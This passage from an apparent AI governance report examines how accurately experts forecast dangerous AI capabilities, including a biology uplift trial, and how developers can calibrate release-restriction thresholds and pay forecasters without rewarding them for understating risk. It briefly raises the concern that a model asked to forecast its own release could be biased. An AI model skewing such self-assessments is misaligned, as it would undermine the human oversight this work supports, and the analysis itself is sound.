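A developer that has chosen a threshold still needs a forecast to compare with it, and the experts who make the forecast may be wrong. Developers rarely publish numerical forecasts of dangerous capabilities, so most evidence on expert accuracy comes from studies in which people predicted test scores, dates or the results of experiments.

### Tests that models passed early

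In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

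| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each of these results had been a dangerous capability and the threshold had been 0.2, the domain experts' forecasts would have triggered a restriction in three of the four cases, and the superforecasters' forecasts would have done so in one, by a narrow margin. A forecast can be much too low and still lead to the right decision if it is above the threshold.

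The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not expect all technology to move slowly. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts' median forecast of the 2024 cost was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, found a larger error on a subject closer to a real trigger. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. The median respondent expected that it would take until after 2030 for an AI model to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model did so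 by April 2025, within months of the survey. This error is worrying for anyone designing a trigger, because a forecast before release concerns what a model can do now or very soon.

Forecasts made since then have mostly been too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, written in October 2026 by a LEAP panellist (Todd, 2026), scores some of the survey's forecasts. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people three hours. Models reached that level in April. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models scored 40% at the end of 2025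 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved such a problem.

A few forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

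Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They also came close on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, where they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their worst miss on a benchmark was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

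The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025, the closest any of these studies came to forecasting a real trigger. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same increase in model autonomy, and 30% for an increase from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three increases happened. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. All three forecasts would have triggered a restriction at a threshold of 20%, but only the cybersecurity and autonomy forecasts would have done so at 50%.

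Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts make such weapons. But developers assign their own risk ratings, and forecasters overestimated how much practical help researchers would measure in a laboratory.

### Help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who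 assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so, and five of the 76 without them.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out.

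| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The miss on the internet-only group could be due to chance. If 12% of such novices could really do the tasks, five or fewer of 76 would succeed in about one trial in eleven. The miss on the other group is too large to be due to chance, because at a true rate of 27%, four or fewer of 77 would succeed in about one trial in a million.

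The trial showed that the forecasters were clearly wrong about the success rate, but it was much less informative about whether language models help, which is what a developer would most want to know. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Under the sample ledger entry for a biology capability, given earlier, a model counted as dangerous if it made novices at least twice as successful. The observed result would be recorded as a "no", although a true doubling is still possible. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

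There were some signs that the models helped. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. Growing cells was also easier for novices than the researchers had expected, with or without a model, so even within one laboratory the researchers made errors in both directions.

Models helped novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on written and coding questions in biology, and found that models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues suggest reasons why this help may not carry over to the laboratory. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong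 answer. In Hong's study, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups in the study named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Models have tended to pass tests sooner than experts predicted, but in this trial experts overestimated how much models would help novices with laboratory work. A developer that raised all its forecasts because of the benchmark results would make its forecasts of practical help less accurate, while lowering them all because of the trial would cause it to miss more of the capabilities that benchmarks measure.

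The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose experts think a model has a 20% chance of passing a virology test, and that a model that passes has a 50% chance of giving real help in a laboratory. If a model that fails can't help, their forecast of real help is 10%. Suppose the correct figures are 80% and 12.5%, which also give 10%. The forecast is then right until somebody runs the test. If the model passes, the result corrects the first error but not the second, so the experts raise their forecast to 50% when it should be 12.5%. With a threshold of 20%, they would restrict a model that they should release.

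The trial is also getting old, since it tested models from mid-2025. Its participants had four hours of training in prompting, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier. Parry and colleagues' forecasters had been too high by a factor of five. After seeing the result, they moved almost all the way to it, predicting that people using models would have a success rate of 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in one in 2030. These forecasts could prove too low if models have improved at laboratory advice as quickly as they have at mathematics.

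People also don't necessarily act on a conditional forecast once the condition is met. In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. A model later did, yet the 77 people in the later survey, asked about a similar outbreak, gave a median of 0.3%, and those who answered again after the trial gave 0.2%. The panels were different and the questions differed slightly, so this doesn't show that anyone went back on a forecast. But a developer that asks experts in advance how worried they would be if a model passed a test should ask them again when it passes.

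### From a few surprises to a calibration curve

A calibration curve shows how often events happened at each forecast probability. Checking forecasts of 10% requires many events that the experts gave 10%, including those that never happened. The four AI questions in the tournament can't be used this way, because the figures are the probabilities experts gave to the outcomes that occurred. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who thought four ranges of scores equally likely would always give 25% to the range that occurred, so the average of 24.6% is not in itself a sign of bad calibration. However, all four results showed faster progress than the experts expected, which suggests an error.

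How strongly it suggests one depends on how closely the four were related. Treat each forecast as the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened. If the four were independent, the domain experts' figures imply that all of them would come true about one time in 500:

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 = 0.002

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same advances in training helped models on all four. If any progress fast enough to win gold at the olympiad would also have produced the other three results, the chance of all four is the chance of the olympiad result, which is 8.6% for the domain experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' probabilities were therefore probably too low, while the domain experts could just have been unlucky.

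Even if we knew that these experts were all too pessimistic, we would not know by how much. Events to which they gave 10% might happen 20% of the time or 70% of the time, and four surprises are compatible with both. The difference might matter little to a developer with a threshold of 0.2, since both rates call for a restriction, but it would matter a great deal to one with a threshold of 0.4, since only the higher rate does.

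More questions would help only if they resembled the forecasts that matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people can be well calibrated on short-range, precise questions, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a named test, and badly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. The question "Could this model give a novice real help with a weapon?" is short-range but vague, and none of these studies shows how well people answer it.

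### Which experts to believe

Risk analysts in other fields have long had to rely on experts when there were few outcomes to check them against. Roger Cooke's "classical model" adds calibration questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, middle and high figure, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. The truth should therefore fall outside the range about once in ten questions. If it falls outside on eight questions out of twenty, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 2,400 attempts. The analyst then gives more weight to experts who are statistically accurate and whose ranges are narrow enough to be useful.

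Most experts do poorly on such tests. In 2021 Cooke and colleagues analysed studies covering roughly 530 experts. They found that weighting experts by performance gave more accurate central estimates than weighting them equally, and that the differences between experts were too large to be luck.

It is hard to say whether domain experts or superforecasters should get more weight on AI. In the tournament, the domain experts gave higher probabilities to the AI results and were more accurate. In the Active Site survey, the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least. Superforecasters gave lower numbers both times, which made them less accurate on the benchmarks but more accurate on the laboratory trial. A developer that weighted forecasters by their accuracy on the tournament's AI questions would favour the group that did worse on the trial. Across all 38 resolved questions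 in the tournament, the groups were about equally accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise finds no empirical basis for deciding how to weight knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting.

The calibration questions should therefore resemble the event that would trigger the restriction. For a biology trigger, they should be about laboratory results rather than benchmark scores. A trial with 150 people is expensive, but each of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked could have been a separate forecasting question, such as what share of novices would keep cells alive through one round of growth. The 22 results are closely related because they come from one group of novices, so they would provide less evidence of calibration than 22 separate trials, but more than a single overall result.

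Combining forecasts is simpler than weighting them, and it helps. In the tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But individuals did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend, and the median did not beat the trend formula either. Many of the questions were about improbable events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors these formulas. Taking the median also does not correct an error that most of the experts share. The median forecasts were off by years on the virology test and by a factor of five on the laboratory trial.

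People who build quantitative models of AI risk now mostly use structured discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, compare and discuss them, and then estimate again. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings about the question, but it can't show whether the group is calibrated. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check their models against.

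### AI forecasters

Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, because few people know both AI and a particular field of risk. This approach became more plausible in 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares its professional forecasters with AI systems. From May to August 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. In the 2026 comparison, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

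In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticizes this extrapolation. It also reports that the company has not found language models equal to its superforecasters in its client work, though it notes that the sample is small. The Metaculus result does not rely on extrapolation, because people and bots answered the same questions in the same months.

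These contests use many short questions with clear answers. In the spring 2026 round, bots forecast 297 questions about events due within a few months, according to Metaculus. Doing well on such questions is weak evidence that a bot, or a person, can judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But AI forecasters can answer thousands of calibration questions cheaply, so an analyst can draw their calibration curve in far more detail than any human panel's. The curve would still describe only the kinds of question used to draw it, and the analyst would have to redraw it whenever the underlying model changed. A developer should also be wary of asking its own model for the forecast that decides whether that model, or its successor, gets released.

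### Forecasts that decide what happens

None of the forecasts in these studies triggered any action, and the studies don't test whether experts would give the same forecasts if those forecasts could delay a release. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to producing forecasts that people can act on in this area, because the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy is slow.

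Even an expert who cares only about being paid for accuracy can have a reason to mislead. Suppose a developer pays $1,000 for each forecast, minus $1,000 times its squared error. If the outcome will become known whatever the developer does, the expert expects to earn the most by being honest. An expert who believes the probability is 0.3 expects $790 for saying 0.3 and less for saying anything else.

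Now suppose experts forecast whether a model will cause harm, and the developer pays only for forecasts it can check. If the model is restricted, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, so the expert isn't paid. With a threshold of 0.2, an expert who believes the probability of harm is 0.3 earns nothing by saying so, but can expect $778 by forecasting 0.19, because the model is then released. A payment meant to encourage honest forecasts therefore rewards the expert for understating the risk and getting a dangerous model released.

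The developer could pay a flat fee for any forecast that leads to a restriction. With this formula and threshold, the right fee is $840. Experts who believe the probability is below 0.2 expect to earn more than $840 from an honest forecast, and those who believe it is above 0.2 would expect to earn less than $840 from a forecast just under the threshold. All experts then have a reason to put the model on the side of 0.2 they believe is correct. But forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 earn the same $840, so the fee has the same weakness as net benefit and gives experts no reason to be honest about anything beyond which side of 0.2 the probability is on.

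The problem gets worse when the developer is choosing between two safeguards. Suppose an expert thinks a serious incident has a 30% chance of happening under safeguard A and a 95% chance under safeguard B. The developer will use the safeguard with the lower forecast, and can score only that forecast. If the expert reports both forecasts honestly, the developer uses A and the expert can expect to be paid $790. If the expert instead says 99% for A and 95% for B, the developer uses B and the expert can expect about $950, because a near-certain incident is easier to predict.

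*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits Othman and Sandholm with the first formal treatment of decisions based on expert forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that changing the scoring rule is not enough to guarantee honest forecasts if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues solved this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and increasing the payment for options that were unlikely to be chosen.

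For the release trigger, the developer would restrict only 95% of the models with forecasts of 0.2 or more. It would release the other 5%, picked at random, and pay 20 times the usual amount for those forecasts. For models with lower forecasts, it would release 95% and pay 1/0.95 times the usual amount. An expert who believes 0.3 now expects 0.05 × 20 × $790, or $790, for reporting 0.3, and $778 for reporting 0.19. The expert again expects more money for an honest forecast, but only because the developer deliberately releases one in twenty of the models it thinks are too dangerous. The developer could instead release one in a thousand and pay 1,000 times the usual amount, but even this would be hard to defend for a model that might help start an epidemic.

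*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes that experts forecast a proxy, something related to the harm that the developer can observe whatever it decides about the release. This is safer than randomizing the decision, and the developer can still score every forecast. One such proxy is the result of a capability test with the filters off. Forecasting capabilities rather than harm therefore makes it easier to reward forecasters as well as to score restrictions. But the proxy has to be closely related to the harm. Paying experts for accurate forecasts of a virology quiz would give them no reason to think about whether novices can grow cells.

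None of this is enough if the expert also cares about the decision. An employee who owns shares in the developer might believe the probability is 0.3 and know that the threshold for restricting the release is 0.2. Saying 0.19 instead of 0.3 lowers the expected payment by only $12, so the employee gains by doing so if a release would raise the value of the shares by more than $12. An employee who believed the probability was 0.9 would lose about $500 in expected payment by saying 0.19. Payments for accuracy therefore protect least against small distortions near the threshold, where they can change the decision. The developer could pay much more for accuracy, compensate the employee for whatever a restriction would cost them, or ask people who have no stake in the release.

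Forecasters' interests can also lead them to make higher forecasts. A safety evaluator may expect to be blamed for missing a danger but not for restricting a release needlessly, and someone who thinks AI development should slow down may welcome any restriction.

There is little evidence on whether experts' forecasts before real releases tend to be too high or too low. METR judged that Anthropic's public report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but this could have been an honest disagreement. In the AI Digest's 2025 survey, which Epoch AI analysed, forecasts for the cybersecurity test were too low partly because many respondents suspected that developers would avoid reporting high scores to escape scrutiny, but developers did report them. A correction based on tournaments, where forecasters had nothing to gain from a release, could therefore be too large or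 too small for a developer's own experts, or even in the wrong direction. To find out, the developer would have to keep a record of its experts' forecasts before real releases and have someone else check the outcomes.

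## Adjusting the trigger for expected miscalibration

A developer whose experts are miscalibrated can correct their forecasts, or keep them and change the probability at which it acts. Either change can make decisions worse, so the developer should first check whether the errors do any harm. In the worked record, the same errors are harmless at a threshold of 0.2 but harmful at 0.05, where the trigger does worse than restricting every model.

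### Which errors do damage

*Calibration of risk prediction models* (Van Calster and Vickers, 2015) simulated forecasts with known errors, using 500,000 cases in each setting so that chance had almost no effect on the results. It started with exact probabilities and distorted them in four ways without changing their ranking. Some sets of forecasts were too high throughout, with a true risk of 20% stated as about 40%, and some were too low throughout. Others stated low risks as even lower and high risks as even higher. The rest were too close to the overall event rate.

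All four kinds of error reduced net benefit. The table shows which sometimes reduced it below that of a policy that ignores forecasts.

| Forecasts | t above the event rate | t below the event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Worse than restrict-none | No harm |
| Too low | No harm | Worse than restrict-all |
| Too extreme | Worse than restrict-none | Worse than restrict-all |
| Too timid | No harm | No harm |

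Suppose the event rate is 0.15 and t is 0.2, so the trigger should be compared with restrict-none. If forecasts are too high, the developer restricts some models whose true probability is only 0.1, and enough of these mistakes make the trigger worse than restricting nothing. If forecasts are too close to the event rate, a model with a forecast of 0.25 has a true probability even further above 0.15, so restricting it is right. The developer will fail to restrict some models that it should have restricted, but it would also fail to restrict them under restrict-none.

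The damage was smaller when the forecasts ranked cases well and when t was close to the event rate. Forecasts can add the most benefit near the event rate, where neither default policy is clearly right, so errors must remove more benefit before the trigger becomes harmful. Van Calster and Vickers also cite two prostate cancer models tested on the same group of men, 40.7% of whom had cancer. The model whose forecasts were too low was harmful at some thresholds below 40.7%, and the one whose forecasts were too high was harmful at some thresholds above it.

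The forecasts in the worked record are too extreme. The experts forecast 0.50 where the event rate was 0.30, and 0.02 where it was 0.10. The overall event rate is 0.15, so the simulations suggest looking for harm both above and below it. The table and all the calculations below assume that every forecast equals its group's average.

| t | Net benefit of the trigger | Net benefit of the better default policy |
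|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.079 | 0.105 (restrict-all) |
| 0.20 | 0.031 | 0 (restrict-none) |
| 0.40 | −0.042 | 0 (restrict-none) |

At 0.40 the developer still restricts the ten models with forecasts of 0.50, although only 30% of them are dangerous.

### Calibration as a guarantee against harm

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) prove in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that forecasts calibrated at every stated value do no harm on average. This follows from the two identities for net benefit. Every restricted model has a forecast of at least t, so with calibrated forecasts the event rate among restricted models is at least t, and the trigger does at least as well as restrict-none. Every released model has a forecast below t, so the event rate among released models is below t, and the trigger does at least as well as restrict-all.

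Weaker kinds of calibration, such as an average forecast that matches the overall event rate, do not guarantee this. In the worked record the two nearly match, yet the trigger is harmful at 0.05.

The guarantee holds only on average. Hoessly adds that people can rarely confirm this kind of calibration, because many forecast values occur only once. The guarantee also applies only to comparisons between the trigger and the two default policies. In one simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, recalibration made a harmful set of forecasts at least as good as the default policies at every threshold, but the true probabilities did better still.

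Calibration at every value is sufficient to prevent harm but not necessary. In Hoessly's example, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 do no harm when the true risks are 0.9 and 0.1. Those forecasts are closer to 0.5 than the true risks, so the example is consistent with the simulations.

A developer with a fixed threshold needs to check only two averages instead of a whole calibration curve. The average forecast must equal the event rate among the restricted models and also among the released ones. Hoessly's calibration term is then zero, and so is the matching correction for released models. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) prove that when a cautious decision-maker knows only that the average forecast is right on each side of the threshold, no rule based on the forecasts has a better worst case than acting on them as if they were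 exact.

### Recalibrating the forecasts

As shown earlier, recalibration changes forecasts of 0.50 in the worked record to 0.30, and forecasts of 0.11 and 0.02 to 0.10. At a threshold of 0.05, all forty forecasts now trigger a restriction, and net benefit rises from 0.079 to 0.105. At a threshold of 0.40, none do, and net benefit rises from −0.042 to 0.

The harm disappears at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.40 because the adjusted trigger leads to the same decisions as the better default policy. The experts' forecasts didn't contain enough information to beat that policy at either threshold, and recalibration can't add information.

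Van Calster and Vickers found the same kind of improvement with real patients. They used data on 150 men from a Norwegian hospital to build a model that predicts whether lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue, in which case surgery brings no benefit. They tested it on 315 men in Indiana. The nodes contained only benign tissue in 52% of the Norwegian cases but 27% of the American ones, and the forecasts were too extreme for the new group. The model was harmful at thresholds up to 0.15 and between 0.65 and 0.90. Recalibration removed the harm, but they corrected the forecasts and scored them using the same American outcomes, which overstates the improvement. The calculation for the worked record has the same weakness.

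The developer also has to choose a method. Isotonic regression, the automatic binning method mentioned earlier, gives 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30 in the worked record. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers. Rossellini and colleagues prove an upper limit on the cutoff calibration error that remains after isotonic regression, and construct a case in which Platt scaling leaves a substantial error however much data the analyst has.

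A simpler correction needs only one number for each expert. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes a "calibration coefficient" from the statistician Dennis Lindley. If the coefficient is 1, the analyst uses the forecast unchanged. For an overconfident expert, the coefficient is below 1 and the analyst makes the forecast less extreme.

For example, the analyst could move every forecast halfway towards the overall event rate of 0.15, measuring distance in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). The forecasts of 0.50, 0.11 and 0.02 would become about 0.30, 0.13 and 0.06. At thresholds of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, the adjusted forecasts lead to the same decisions as full recalibration. A single coefficient is easier to estimate from a few cases than a separate event rate for each group, but it will fit badly if the experts are overconfident about high risks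 but not low ones.

Old corrections may also stop working if new models are more often dangerous than old ones. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) tests a correction for AI forecasters that pulls forecasts towards a base rate. When the base rate changed, the correction still improved the forecasts if the analyst estimated the new base rate from 30 questions and kept the strength of the pull the same. This worked at every base rate from 10% to 90% on two sets of questions. If the share of dangerous models doubled to 0.30, a developer using the halfway correction could update the base rate in the same way, which would move a forecast of 0.02 to 0.09 instead of 0.06.

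However, the test simulated each new base rate by giving different weights to the same forecasts, so it can't show whether forecasters stay equally overconfident when the subject changes. A developer is also unlikely to have 30 outcomes from a new generation of models before it has to decide whether to restrict the first model's release.

Correcting only the forecasts near the threshold targets those most likely to change a decision, but a correction based on such a narrow range of cases can do more harm than the original error. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of doing this on 59 combinations of dataset and threshold. For simple regression models, average net benefit rose by amounts that could be due to chance. For a more flexible kind of model, it fell from 67% of the maximum possible to 65% with one method and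 63% with the other. Ordinary training may have left these models with little miscalibration to correct, and human experts could have more.

### Moving the trigger

Recalibration requires a record of how similar forecasts turned out. A developer without one may still have a rough idea of how far off its experts are likely to be. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona propose a rule that requires only the size of the error.

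The decision threshold sets the penalty for needless restrictions and also triggers restrictions. The same number suits both purposes only if the forecasts are calibrated. Suppose a developer's threshold is 0.05, and the experts say 0.03 when the true probability is 0.06. The developer should restrict at 0.03, because the true probability is above its threshold. It should still score the results with the odds for 0.05, because its values haven't changed. In what follows, t sets the penalty for needless restrictions, and the developer restricts a model when the forecast is above a separate cut-off, u.

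Rothblum and Yona define the regret of a cut-off as the net benefit of the best cut-off in hindsight minus the net benefit of the one chosen. They assume that the forecasts have a calibration error of at most α, consider every set of forecasts and outcomes consistent with that limit, and choose the cut-off whose worst possible regret is smallest. The calibration error can be either the largest gap between any stated forecast and its event rate or the average of these gaps over all cases.

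| Decision threshold | u for a maximum error of α | u for an average error of α |
|---|---|---|
| Below α | 2t − α, or 0 if that is negative | 1 + α − α/t, or the lowest value on the forecasting scale if that is higher |
| From α to 1 − α | t | t |
| Above 1 − α | 2t − (1 − α), or 1 if that is lower | αt/(1 − t), or 1 if that is lower |

The formula for the maximum error always gives the same decisions as restricting the model when the midpoint of the possible true probabilities is above t. Suppose t is 0.05, α is 0.08 and an expert says 0.04. The true probability could be as high as 0.12 but can't be below zero, so the midpoint is 0.06, which is above 0.05, and the developer should restrict the model. The formula puts the cut-off at 2 × 0.05 − 0.08, or 0.02, and the expert's forecast is above that too. When t is between α and 1 − α, forecasts near t could be wrong by the same amount in either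 direction, so there is no reason to move the cut-off.

For a given α, the average version is more cautious near zero. An average error of 0.08 allows some forecasts to be wrong by far more than 0.08, as long as most are close.

The gaps in the worked record are 0.20 for the ten highest forecasts, 0.01 for the middle ten and 0.08 for the lowest twenty. The maximum error is therefore 0.20, and the average error is:

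(10 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.08) / 40 = 0.0925

| t | u using the average error of 0.0925 | u using the maximum error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Lowest value on the scale | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.065 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.2, neither version changes anything. With the average error, the cut-off starts to fall when t drops below 0.0925 and reaches the bottom of the scale at about 0.085. The developer then restricts every model except those with the lowest forecast experts can give, which is 1% if they forecast in whole percentages from 1% to 99%. At t = 0.05, the developer therefore restricts all forty models, for a net benefit of 0.105, the same result as with recalibration.

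The two methods agree here because the experts' harmful error was that some forecasts were too low. Suppose instead that all thirty models with forecasts of 0.11 or 0.02 had been safe. Every group's forecast would then have been too high, and the average error would have been 0.0875, almost the same as before. At t = 0.05, Rothblum and Yona's rule would still restrict all forty models, for a net benefit of 0.026. Leaving the trigger alone would give 0.053, and recalibration would give 0.066 by releasing all the safe models in the lower two groups. The rule doesn't depend on the direction of past errors, so a developer that knows the direction should recalibrate. For AI, the direction may depend on the question, since experts' forecasts have tended to be too low for benchmarks and were too high for practical help in the laboratory.

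### Rare catastrophes

Some restrictions have thresholds far below any calibration error that experts could credibly claim. If a restriction costs $100 million and would avert $20 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, t is 0.005. The formula for the average error puts the cut-off above zero only if:

α < t/(1 − t)

The right-hand side is the odds at the threshold. At t = 0.005, the experts' average error would have to be less than about half a percentage point for their forecasts to matter much. The error in the worked record is 18 times as large. A few dozen releases are too few to show that an error is that small, since Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 events and 200 non-events for drawing a calibration curve.

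Under the worst-case rule, forecasts of 2% and 90% then lead to the same decision. The developer restricts nearly every model, and a better panel of experts would make no difference unless its error was extremely small. If experts can go as low as 0.1%, the decision depends on whether they say 0.1% or 0.2%, a distinction that few people can make reliably. An expert who wanted the model released would only have to choose the lowest number.

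The developer can still release models, because each restriction has its own threshold. In an earlier example, t was 0.05 for adding filters and 0.40 for withholding the model. With an average error of 0.0925, the developer should put filters on almost every model and use the unadjusted forecasts to decide which ones to withhold.

That compromise fails if the possible harm is so large that even the threshold for withholding a model is tiny. If withholding costs an extra $200 million and averts an extra $20 billion in harm, t is 0.01, and a developer following the rule would withhold almost every model. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to dispute the estimate of harm, the size of the calibration error or the decision to plan for the worst case.

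Outside information can be a good reason to reject the worst case. Suppose the developer has strong evidence that at most one model in a thousand has the capability. At t = 0.005, restricting every model would have a net benefit of −0.004 or less, so releasing them all would be better. The rule doesn't take this evidence into account, because it includes no assumption about how common dangerous models are. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that the rule suits a decision-maker who knows nothing about the forecasts except a limit on their error. They suggest that the rule could be different if the decision-maker also knew how the forecasts were distributed, as any developer with a set of forecasts would.

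### The cost of planning for the worst

The main objection to the rule is that it adds too much caution to a decision threshold that already reflects how much worse it is to miss a danger than to restrict a safe model. Suppose again that t is 0.05 and the maximum error is 0.08. Suppose also that when the experts say 0.04, the true probability is 0.03 nine times out of ten and 0.12 the rest of the time. The average is 0.039, which is below t, so a developer that wants the highest expected gain should release these models. The rule restricts them because the midpoint of the possible range is 0.06.

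Rothblum and Yona's own experiments support the objection. They used data on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries to predict who would die within six months. Their basic model was well calibrated. Over 100 random splits of the data, adjusting the cut-off for the average error produced a small gain, but adjusting it for the maximum error often reduced net benefit. The largest errors were among the few patients with high forecasts, but that adjustment also changed decisions about patients with low forecasts, for whom the model was useful.

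The same problem occurs in the worked record. Its maximum error of 0.20 comes from the ten highest forecasts. At a threshold of 0.15, the maximum-error rule lowers the cut-off to 0.10, so the developer also restricts the ten models with forecasts of 0.11. Only one of them is dangerous, and net benefit falls from 0.044 to 0.029. The average-error rule leaves the cut-off at 0.15, so net benefit stays at 0.044.

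The average version also loses benefit when the assumed error is too large. Rothblum and Yona trained models on different amounts of data and adjusted the cut-off for assumed errors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With little training data, the forecasts were poor and the adjustment helped. With more data, the forecasts improved, and adjusting for a large assumed error removed much of their benefit.

Caution did help when the model was unreliable for a particular group. Rothblum and Yona trained a model on data that didn't show which patients had suffered from a lack of oxygen, then tested it on those patients separately. Its forecasts for them were badly calibrated, and at some thresholds using it was worse than a default policy. Adjusting for an average error of 0.2 removed nearly all of this harm. A developer faces a similar situation when experts who have mostly judged chatbots have to judge a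 new kind of system.

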